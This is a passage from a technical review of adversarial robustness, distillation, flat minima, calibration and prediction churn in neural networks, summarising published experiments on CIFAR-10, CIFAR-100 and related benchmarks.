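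Later in 2016, Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* presented three stronger attacks, which succeeded every time against both distilled and ordinary networks. The paper also showed that altered images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence fooled the distilled network too, so an attacker could succeed without using the distilled network's gradients.

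This kind of false protection is called gradient masking. A model is robust if no small change to the input fools it, but a failed attack shows only that one method did not find such a change. Measured robustness is therefore an upper limit on the true robustness, and a better attack can lower the measured value. Many later papers use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, to make the limit more reliable.

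The targets in defensive distillation were probably not very soft either. The teacher also trained at the high temperature, so its logits were larger, and dividing them by that temperature would have left its outputs about as confident as an ordinary network's. Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019) tested softer targets in *Adversarially Robust Distillation* by distilling an ordinary ResNet-18 into a new copy at temperature 30. The student was slightly more accurate than the teacher on CIFAR-10, at 94.92 per cent against 94.75, but both scored 0.0 per cent on adversarial images.

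### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

Adversarial training is the most effective defence in practice. At each step, it first alters the training images to increase the network's loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. If δ is the change to an image x, the aim is to find weights that minimise the average of

max H(y, s(x + δ)), with no pixel changed by more than ε

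In experiments on small images, ε is usually 8/255 of the full range of brightness. The standard way to search for a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss and brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. Adversarial training is slow because it includes this search. In Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training of a MobileNetV2 took 41 hours, compared with five for ordinary distillation.

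Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary and adversarial training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.65 to 83.38 per cent, while accuracy under attack, called robust accuracy, rose from 0 to 45.83 per cent against AutoAttack.

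In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed that networks often lose robust accuracy late in adversarial training. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) describes this "robust overfitting" as a loss on adversarial images that keeps falling on the training set but eventually rises on the test set. The problem may not show up in accuracy on unaltered images, which rose by about one point between the best and last checkpoints of Zi and colleagues' network while robust accuracy fell by about two.

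In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) compared the best and last checkpoints of their ResNet-18. By the last checkpoint, the network had lost its resistance to small adversarial changes on 10.2 per cent of the test images and gained it on only 3.3 per cent. It still classified more than 95 per cent of the newly vulnerable images correctly when they were unaltered.

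### Why an earlier copy might help

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) attributes robust overfitting to labels that no longer fit the altered images. If an attack makes a picture of a dog look somewhat like a cat, a suitable target might be 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat", but adversarial training still uses the original one-hot label. The network can reach full confidence on many such images only by memorising them. An earlier copy of the network that has not yet memorised them can provide less confident targets, much as earlier predictions can help when some training labels are wrong.

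Two later papers give similar explanations for robust overfitting, and both replace one-hot labels with targets based on self-distillation. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, blame overconfident one-hot targets and find that robust models tend to have smoother outputs. *Soften to Defend* (2024) links the overfitting to memorising noisy labels.

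Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already used self-distillation against robust overfitting in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. They combined soft targets from two networks trained in advance with an average of the student's weights over training. Across several datasets and types of attack, the combination raised ordinary accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points. They also tested their networks with adversarial images made for other models, to rule out gradient masking.

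These results do not separate the effect of the soft targets from that of the weight averaging. Chen and colleagues considered the averaging and an additional, ordinarily trained teacher essential, but Dong and colleagues found that an adversarially trained self-teacher could prevent robust overfitting without either if its temperature and mixing weight were well tuned. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) finds that averaging does not fully prevent this overfitting, because the older weights gradually drop out of the running average.

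### What kind of soft target helps

Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without one-hot labels, using soft targets from one of three sources: label smoothing, a larger network trained normally, or a network of the same larger design trained adversarially. In each case, the student learned to match the targets on both unaltered and adversarial images. The table also includes two of their baselines, which use different losses and training schedules, so comparisons with those rows are only rough. All figures are accuracies under AutoAttack.

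| Targets | Best checkpoint (%) | Last checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 45.83 | 43.64 |
| Label smoothing | 47.88 | 43.92 |
| Ordinary teacher | 42.87 | 42.08 |
| Robust teacher | 51.49 | 51.32 |
| One-hot labels and the network's own outputs (TRADES) | 49.23 | 49.27 |

Label smoothing was about two points better than one-hot labels at the best checkpoint, but it lost almost all of this advantage by the end of training. The ordinary teacher's targets were worse than one-hot labels throughout. Only the robust teacher gave a large gain that lasted, so being soft was not enough to make a target useful.

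The last row is the closest to distillation between components of one model. TRADES, a method from 2019, trains a network on the true labels for original images and adds a KL penalty that pulls its output on each altered image towards its output on the original. Zi and colleagues describe this as self-distillation. The teacher and student have the same weights, and the teacher's only advantage is that it receives the original image. But TRADES does not always prevent robust overfitting. In Lee and Chung's runs, 7.3 per cent of test images lost their resistance to attack late in TRADES training and 3.7 per cent gained it, a smaller net loss than with standard adversarial training.

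A robust teacher's outputs can pass on some robustness even if the student never trains on an altered image. Goldblum and colleagues trained MobileNetV2 on an adversarially trained ResNet-18's outputs for unaltered images only, and the student reached 38.21 per cent robust accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with the teacher's 44.46 per cent. But the effect was fragile. Giving the true labels 1 per cent of the weight in the loss reduced the student's robust accuracy to 28.36 per cent, and giving them half reduced it to 2.73 per cent. With a larger robust teacher, the student reached only 5.46 per cent even without the labels.

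Goldblum and colleagues' main method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), is more dependable. It minimises

(1 − α) · H(y, s(x)) + α · T² · D(t(x), s(x + δ))

where D is the KL divergence at temperature T. The teacher sees the original image and the student has to give the same answer for the altered one. With an ordinary ResNet-18 as the teacher, MobileNetV2 reached 44.61 per cent robust accuracy, below the 46.90 per cent that it reached through adversarial training on labels. Training on altered images therefore made the student fairly robust, but the ordinary teacher's targets were worse than the labels.

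### Students more robust than their teachers

When the teacher was robust, ARD sometimes produced students that were more robust than the teacher, including students of the same size. All the teachers in the table had adversarial training. The students trained only on the teachers' outputs (α = 1), and ARD used labels only to create the altered images.

| Student | Teacher | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
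|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | None (labels) | 76.54 | 44.46 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | 79.49 | 51.21 |
| MobileNetV2 | None (labels) | 80.50 | 46.90 |
| MobileNetV2 | MobileNetV2 | 81.22 | 47.95 |
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 79.47 | 50.22 |

The last row is evidence that a weaker teacher can help. ResNet-18 has about five times as many parameters as MobileNetV2, but after adversarial training on labels it was less accurate than MobileNetV2 on both altered and unaltered images. Distilling from ResNet-18 still raised MobileNetV2's robust accuracy by 3.3 points over training on labels, although accuracy on unaltered images fell by one point.

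However, the ResNet-18 baseline was unusually poor. Zi and colleagues' baseline reached 83.38 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 49.11 per cent under a similar PGD attack. Better training or earlier stopping might therefore have produced much of the 6.8-point gain from distilling ResNet-18 into itself.

Zi and colleagues confirmed with AutoAttack that a ResNet-18 student could be more robust than a robust teacher with the same architecture. They also tried five larger teachers. The student's robustness rose with the teacher's at first, peaked with a teacher about four and a half times the student's size, and then fell. They suggest that the largest teachers were too complex for the student to learn from.

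### The best and last checkpoints as teachers

In May 2026, Lee and Chung proposed a different explanation for why very robust teachers can fail. In one experiment, they adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and used two checkpoints from that run as teachers. One was the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, usually from between epochs 100 and 120, and the other was the overfitted network at the end. Each taught a new ResNet-18 through ARD. The best checkpoint reduced robust overfitting in its student, while the last one made it worse. Lee and Chung show this result as training curves and do not give the final accuracies.

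The two teachers had the same architecture, training data and starting weights, so none of these can explain the difference. The better teacher had trained for about half as long and fitted the altered training images less well, but it was more robust on new images. Lee and Chung chose this teacher using the test set, which may slightly exaggerate its advantage.

They trace the difference to images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of each design, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and used each network's best checkpoint. All 60 ResNet-18s misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training images under attack. The number was 8,979 for the smaller MobileNetV2 and 1,559 for a large WideResNet, so whether an image is "unlearnable" depends on the network.

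In another test, they shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on the whole set. The network still fitted nearly all of these images by the end of training, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. But shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously harmed performance. The network had evidently been memorising the unlearnable images without learning anything useful from their correct labels.

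A teacher can encourage or prevent this by changing the slope of the loss. Suppose there are two classes and the student gives each a probability of 0.5 on an unlearnable image. If a confident teacher gives the labelled class a target close to 1, the slope for that class (the student's probability minus the target) is about −0.5, the same as with a one-hot label. The student has no robust feature to use, so it fits irrelevant details of the image, which an attacker can later exploit. If the teacher also gives each class 0.5, the slope is zero and the loss doesn't push the student to fit those details.

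Lee and Chung study a two-layer network that cannot use one of two robust features. They prove that, after long enough training, the robust error on new learnable images approaches zero with an uncertain teacher but stays near one half or higher with a confident one. The proof assumes that unlearnable images are rare and that training attacks alter only the informative part of an image.

The theorem does not quite cover the checkpoint experiment. In the theorem, the teacher is confident because it uses a real feature that the student cannot represent. The last checkpoint has the same design as its student, so it must have become confident by memorising. The targets would be similarly harmful in both cases.

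### Choosing a teacher by its uncertainty

The proposed criterion for a good teacher is high average entropy in its predictions on the unlearnable images. These are approximately the images that a single adversarially trained network misclassifies under attack at its best checkpoint. Across 19 published robust teachers, this entropy correlated above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, while the teacher's own robustness did not predict the student's.

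The table gives Lee and Chung's results for four WideResNet teachers and a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The maximum entropy with ten classes is about 2.3. The last two columns show the student's robust accuracy when pixels could change by at most 8/255 or 2/255 in training and testing.

| Teacher (depth–width) | Teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Entropy on unlearnable images | Student, 8/255 (%) | Student, 2/255 (%) |
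|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34–10 | 56.94 | 1.906 | 55.47 | 80.18 |
| 70–16 | 64.20 | 1.582 | 53.48 | 81.42 |
| 94–16 | 73.71 | 0.872 | 44.39 | 79.89 |
| 28–10 | 63.38 | 0.198 | 41.85 | 79.46 |

The least robust teacher had the most robust student at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but at 2/255 all the students were within two points of one another. This fits the explanation, because only 38 training images were unlearnable for ResNet-18 at that smaller limit.

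They also compared a confident teacher with an uncertain one in five distillation methods. The confident teacher was more than eight points more robust under AutoAttack, but its students averaged 40.68 per cent, compared with 50.59 per cent for the uncertain teacher's students. Robust accuracy under PGD fell from its peak by an average of 7.23 points with the confident teacher and 0.53 points with the uncertain one.

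The two teachers differed in more than their uncertainty on unlearnable images. The uncertain teacher came from *LTD* (2021), which trains networks on soft labels and keeps the student's temperature the same in training and use to avoid the gradient masking of defensive distillation. Because of the soft labels, this teacher may be less confident on other images too. A cleaner test would use the confident teacher and soften its targets only on the unlearnable images.

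### Whether softness is enough

In Lee and Chung's theory, the teacher has to be confident on learnable images and uncertain on the rest, so the softness of its labels has to vary from image to image, as in Zhang and Sabuncu's adaptive smoothing. Standard label smoothing softens every label equally, which may be why its advantage in Zi and colleagues' experiment did not last.

The ideal teacher in this theory does not need to distinguish plausible wrong classes from implausible ones, and its outputs on unlearnable images contain no information about the correct answer. Softening the labels could therefore be enough if it is done on the right images. Real robust teachers may also pass on useful information about which classes are similar. Shuffling a robust teacher's wrong-class probabilities, as Furlanello and colleagues did with ordinary teachers, would show how much this information matters.

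The theory also suggests how a weaker component might make a stronger one more robust. Smaller networks have more unlearnable images, so a shallow classifier would probably be uncertain about most of the images that the full network cannot learn, unless it had memorised them. But it would also be uncertain about some images that the full network could learn, and its soft targets might make those harder for the full network to learn. None of these experiments used a shallow classifier to teach a deeper one.

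## Flat minima, calibration and the stability of outputs

A model's answers can change without an adversarial attack, for example when a photograph is blurred or the model is retrained with a different random seed. One theory is that self-distillation makes answers more stable by leading training to flat minima, where the weights can change slightly without raising the loss much.

### Flat and sharp minima

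Training usually ends near a minimum of the loss. The minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Zhang and colleagues give the usual argument for preferring flat minima, which is that the loss on new data has a slightly different shape from the training loss, and this mismatch does more harm at a sharp minimum.

Near a minimum, changing the weights by a small amount δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Here H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to every pair of weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in different directions. If every weight receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average increase in the loss is about

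½σ² · trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 10 and 1 and σ = 0.1, the increase is 0.055. The largest eigenvalue measures the curvature in the worst direction.

Zhang and colleagues applied such noise to two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, one with their self-distillation method and one in the ordinary way. As they increased the noise, the self-distilled network's training accuracy stayed very high, while the ordinary network's fell steeply. The training loss showed the same pattern. They plot these results for only one pair of networks.

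The test does not show that soft targets led the network to a flatter minimum, because it did not include a network trained with deep supervision only. The deepest classifier, whose output was tested, learns from labels alone in this method, and the label losses of the auxiliary classifiers could have produced the effect.

### Flatness as an explanation

Pham and colleagues directly measured the Hessian in networks trained by repeated self-distillation. They first checked that self-distillation also helps when the teacher is well trained. With strong data augmentation, one round raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 97.16 to 97.40 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 78.22 to 80.71 per cent on CIFAR-100.

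On CIFAR-10, the first student had a smaller trace and a smaller largest eigenvalue than its teacher. Further rounds did not steadily flatten the minimum or raise accuracy. Pham and colleagues therefore prefer flatness to multi-view theory as an explanation. They also found that averaging the networks from successive rounds worked less well than averaging independently trained ones. That result is less of a problem for multi-view theory, because averaging networks that have already learned each other's features would add little.

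Their other results weaken the case for flatness. The students were flatter than networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method designed to find flat minima, but the SAM networks were often more accurate. Without strong augmentation, ResNet-18 reached 96.25 per cent with SAM and at most 95.84 per cent after one round of self-distillation. Augmentation made the teacher's minimum sharper but raised the teacher's accuracy by about 1.6 points. On photographs of house numbers, the most accurate network was sharper than its teacher.

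| ResNet-18, house numbers | Accuracy (%) | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23 | 197.5 | 9.2 |
| First student | 95.94 | 205.8 | 11.2 |
| Second student | 95.67 | 98.6 | 8.3 |
| Third student | 95.17 | 271.7 | 12.9 |

A more basic objection is that flatness alone does not imply better generalisation, as Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 and Pham and colleagues acknowledge. Measures of flatness depend on how the weights are scaled, and rescaling the weights can leave the predictions unchanged. For example, suppose a network with two weights predicts w₁w₂ for an input of 1, and the correct answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the trace of the Hessian at a perfect fit is w₁² + w₂². The trace is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), yet both networks make the same prediction for every input.

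This affects the weight-noise test too. If self-distillation leads to larger weights, the same noise disturbs them proportionally less. Scaling the noise to the size of the weights in each layer would make the comparison fairer.

### Bounds that include the teacher's flatness

In *On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation*, Li and He (2026) relate the student's generalisation gap to its teacher's. They treat training as a random process that turns a dataset into a model. If G_T and G_S are the expected gaps of teacher and student, then under certain conditions

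G_S ≤ G_T + σ√(2K)

Here σ measures how much the teacher's gap varies between training runs and datasets, rather than the noise in the weights as before. K is the KL divergence between the student's training process, including the labels it gets from the teacher, and the teacher's own. If G_T is 0.10, σ is 0.02 and K is 2, the student's gap is at most 0.14.

A second bound adds the average rise in the teacher's loss on new data when its weights move randomly within a small radius, but can have a smaller multiplier for √(2K). If the loss is flatter near the teacher than in the worst case elsewhere, the second bound is tighter for every radius below a certain limit.

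The first bound is never smaller than the teacher's own gap, so it cannot explain why a student would generalise better than its teacher. Li and He also prove a lower bound, which allows for such an improvement if the two training processes differ enough. But a small gap does not guarantee a small error, especially as they measure the student's training loss against the teacher's labels. A barely trained teacher, for example, can have a small gap because it does badly on both training data and new data. The paper has no experiments, and the radius still depends on the scale of the weights.

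### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Altering the input images tests stability without comparing weights. CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, simulated weather and other damage, at five levels of severity. *SAFE-KD* reports errors at the third level for networks with several exits.

| Training | Error at the first exit (%) | Error at the last exit (%) |
|---|---|---|
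| Labels at every exit | 35.4 | 22.1 |
| Labels and a running-average teacher | 32.8 | 21.5 |
| The same, with the last exit also teaching earlier ones | 30.2 | 20.9 |

Distillation helped the first exit much more than the last. The gain at the last exit may not be specific to corrupted images, because the full method also changed accuracy on clean CIFAR-10. That change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 2.9, depending on the network, compared with training with labels at every exit.

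Arani, Sarfraz and Zonooz (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Robustness with Noisy Collaboration in Knowledge Distillation*, separated the two effects by counting only images that the student classified correctly before corruption. Their teacher was a separate network with about three times as many parameters as the student. After ordinary distillation, the student still classified an average of 74.6 per cent of these images correctly across 19 kinds of corruption.

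They then left dropout on in the teacher, so that its soft targets for the same image varied. The student's accuracy on clean images rose from 94.28 to as much as 94.67 per cent. This accuracy kept rising up to a dropout rate of 0.4, although the teacher's own accuracy began to fall above 0.2. A weaker teacher therefore produced a student that was more accurate on clean images but hardly more robust to corruption, with its average accuracy on corrupted images staying between 74.6 and 75.1 per cent.

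Adding Gaussian noise to the student's images but not the teacher's had a much larger effect. The table shows the results for two noise levels, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Corruption in the test | No added noise (%) | Noise of 0.05 (%) | Noise of 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 19 | 74.6 | 83.9 | 86.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.8 | 84.7 | 98.2 |
| Fog | 89.3 | 75.8 | 55.9 |
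| Changed contrast | 78.0 | 59.1 | 43.3 |

Training with noise made the student resistant to noise but worse at coping with fog, a difference that is not visible in the average. It also lowered accuracy on clean images, to 92.57 per cent at the 0.05 noise level.

*Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher* (2023) tested four corruptions of CIFAR-100 and found that the type of augmentation also mattered. Combining distillation with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, improved accuracy and calibration under snow and frost. Cutout, which blanks out part of each image, lowered overall accuracy.

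None of these image experiments used a shallow classifier to teach a deeper one. Lu and Liu found that weak teachers improved language models on text from other sources, which is more relevant to unfamiliar data.

### Calibration error

A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are correct. To measure this, researchers usually sort the test predictions into groups by confidence and compute

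Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. This is the expected calibration error.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images. It is 95 per cent confident about 60 of them and gets 51 (85 per cent) right. It is 60 per cent confident about the other 40 and gets 26 (65 per cent) right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The average confidence is 81 per cent and the overall accuracy is 77 per cent. These differ by only 0.04 because overconfidence in one group partly cancels underconfidence in the other.

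Good calibration does not require high accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a model that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than chance.

### When students inherit overconfidence

Soft targets improve calibration when the student would otherwise be overconfident and the teacher's targets reduce its confidence by about the right amount. If a student would be 95 per cent confident but right only 85 per cent of the time, lowering its confidence to 85 per cent removes the calibration error, but lowering it to 75 per cent makes the student equally underconfident. Zhang and Sabuncu saw both effects when they varied the teacher's temperature.

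Teachers are often overconfident. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) attributes this to training with cross-entropy and proposes softening the teacher's outputs with a suitable temperature. *Trust the uncertain teacher* (2026) warns that softened targets can still be too sharp, so the student also learns the teacher's confident mistakes.

*Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) gives an example with multiple-choice mathematics questions. The teacher, a language model, had an average confidence of 74.5 per cent but an accuracy of 44.7 per cent. For a smaller student trained on its outputs, the figures were 48 and 26.6 per cent. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the teacher's internal activations as input, and used its outputs as the training targets instead. The probe had an average confidence of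 52 per cent and an accuracy of 50.3 per cent, and its student had 35.5 and 29.4 per cent. The probe was therefore a better teacher than the model's final output, though its student was a separate model. These averages can hide errors that cancel, as in the example above.

A probe can also be used to train the model that contains it. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained versions of the language model Qwen3-14B to state their confidence in their answers. One version learned from a probe's scores and another from the original model's stated confidence. Where the original model was most overconfident relative to the probe, the first version's stated confidence stayed within 0.16 of the probe's score, while the second's was 0.59 away. A third version learned from how often the model gave the same answer in repeated attempts. On 13.4 per cent of the questions, this frequency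 was far below the probe's score and underestimated accuracy by 0.38, and the third version copied that error too.

Self-distillation is another source of overconfidence when the teacher's input contains extra material. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) points out that a teacher that can see the correct answer is almost certain of it. If the student solves a problem in 40 per cent of its attempts, its stated confidence should be 0.4, but the teacher's target may be close to 1. The student then learns to be more confident than its own information justifies.

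A weak teacher can still be well calibrated. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) combined distillation with mixup and tried teachers of different quality. The student of an accurate but overconfident teacher was better calibrated than the teacher. A weaker but fairly well-calibrated teacher limited the student's accuracy but not its calibration. The researchers credit mixup with much of this, so the results do not show what the soft targets would have done alone.

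### Agreement between the exits of one network

In an early-exit network, a confident mistake at a shallow exit prevents deeper exits from correcting it. *SAFE-KD* trains the earlier exits to agree with the last, then uses held-out images to set a confidence threshold for each exit. For a target error of 5 per cent, it chooses the loosest threshold that keeps the estimated error among accepted images at or below the target.

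On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, the observed error among images that stopped early was 4.8 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for a baseline that stopped at 90 per cent confidence and 7.5 per cent for one that stopped when entropy was low. The next table shows how the training method affected the computation needed for the same target.

| Training | Average share of the network's depth used (%) | Accuracy (%) |
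|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 88 | 79.5 |
| Ordinary distillation | 75 | 81.1 |
| *SAFE-KD* without agreement between exits | 68 | 81.5 |
| Full *SAFE-KD* | 59 | 82.3 |

Training the exits to agree let more images stop early and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. This is only indirect evidence that the exits agreed more, because the paper does not report how often they gave the same answer. The paper also claims better calibration, but its tables do not report calibration error. The low error among accepted images does not show that calibration improved, because a threshold chosen on held-out data can correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low.

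Some of the baselines also look poorly tuned. For one transformer on CIFAR-100, ordinary distillation reduced accuracy from 88.7 to 44.4 per cent. The guarantee on errors assumes that new images come from the same source as the held-out ones, so it does not cover corrupted images.

### Prediction churn

Two training runs can produce models that are equally accurate but give different answers for many inputs. Churn is the share of inputs for which two models' top answers differ. If each model misclassifies 8 of 100 images, churn can range from zero, when they give the same wrong answers to the same images, to 16 per cent, when their mistakes do not overlap.

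Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 five times. Accuracy was about 91.7 per cent each time, but pairs of runs disagreed on about 8 per cent of the test images on average. Using the same starting weights reduced this disagreement, called churn, to 5.7 per cent, while keeping only the order of examples the same made almost no difference. On graphics processors, churn was still 3.7 per cent when every controllable setting was the same, because tiny differences in the calculations grew during training.

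Churn is more likely when the top two classes have similar probabilities, since a small change can then reverse their order. Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore propose, as one remedy, making the network more confident. This could worsen the calibration of an overconfident network, so reducing churn can conflict with improving calibration.

Distillation can instead reduce the differences between runs. In *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation*, Anil, Pereyra and colleagues (2018) trained copies of a network in parallel, with each copy learning from the labels and the average prediction of the others. This reduced churn between retrained models, as an ensemble does, but only one network has to run after training. The copies trained separately at first, which kept them different for longer. Predictions from copies tens of thousands of updates out of date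 still worked in some experiments.

Developers also want a new version of a model to agree with the one it replaces. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, proved that using the old model as a teacher is closely related to putting an explicit limit on churn. They measure churn by the KL divergence from the old model's output t to the new model's output s. Suppose each unit of this divergence costs μ. For a given input with true class probabilities p, the aim is to minimise

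H(p, s) + μ · KL(t ‖ s)

If the new model can express any distribution, the best output is (p + μt)/(1 + μ). With α = μ/(1 + μ), this becomes (1 − α)p + αt, which is also the average blended target in distillation at temperature 1. A stricter limit on churn therefore corresponds to a higher mixing weight α.

In Jiang and colleagues' main experiments, the old model trained on 1,000 examples and the new one on those plus 1,000 more. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest churn among those at least as accurate as ordinary retraining from scratch. The table gives churn in per cent, averaged over 100 runs. A dash means no setting was accurate enough.

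| Data | Retraining from scratch | Starting from the old weights | Two new networks teaching each other | Old model as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.7 | – | – | 4.8 |
| Clothing | 18.5 | – | 16.5 | 11.9 |
| House numbers | 32.1 | 26.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.0 | 47.6 | 44.6 | 29.1 |

The old model had seen only half of the student's examples and no others, so it was probably the weaker of the two. It still made the student much steadier without reducing its accuracy. Churn was so high because the training sets were very small, and the benefit may be smaller for models trained on more data. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) introduced a later method, AMC, which reduced churn more than either distillation or ensembles.

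Some churn is necessary for improvement. If an old model is right 80 per cent of the time and its replacement 90 per cent, they must disagree on at least 10 per cent of inputs. A perfect copy of the old model would have no churn but would keep every mistake. Suppose there are two classes, and the true probability of "cat" for an image is 0.9 but the old model outputs 0.3. At α = 0.5 the best output is 0.6, which corrects the answer, but at α = 0.8 it is 0.42, which preserves the mistake.

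An older method, anchor, uses the old model's predictions only where its top answer matches the label. On CIFAR-10, anchor's churn was 45.8 per cent, compared with 29.1 per cent for ordinary distillation. Jiang and colleagues argue that anchor discards useful information when the old model narrowly prefers the wrong class. But churn also falls when the new model repeats the old model's mistakes, which may explain part of distillation's advantage.
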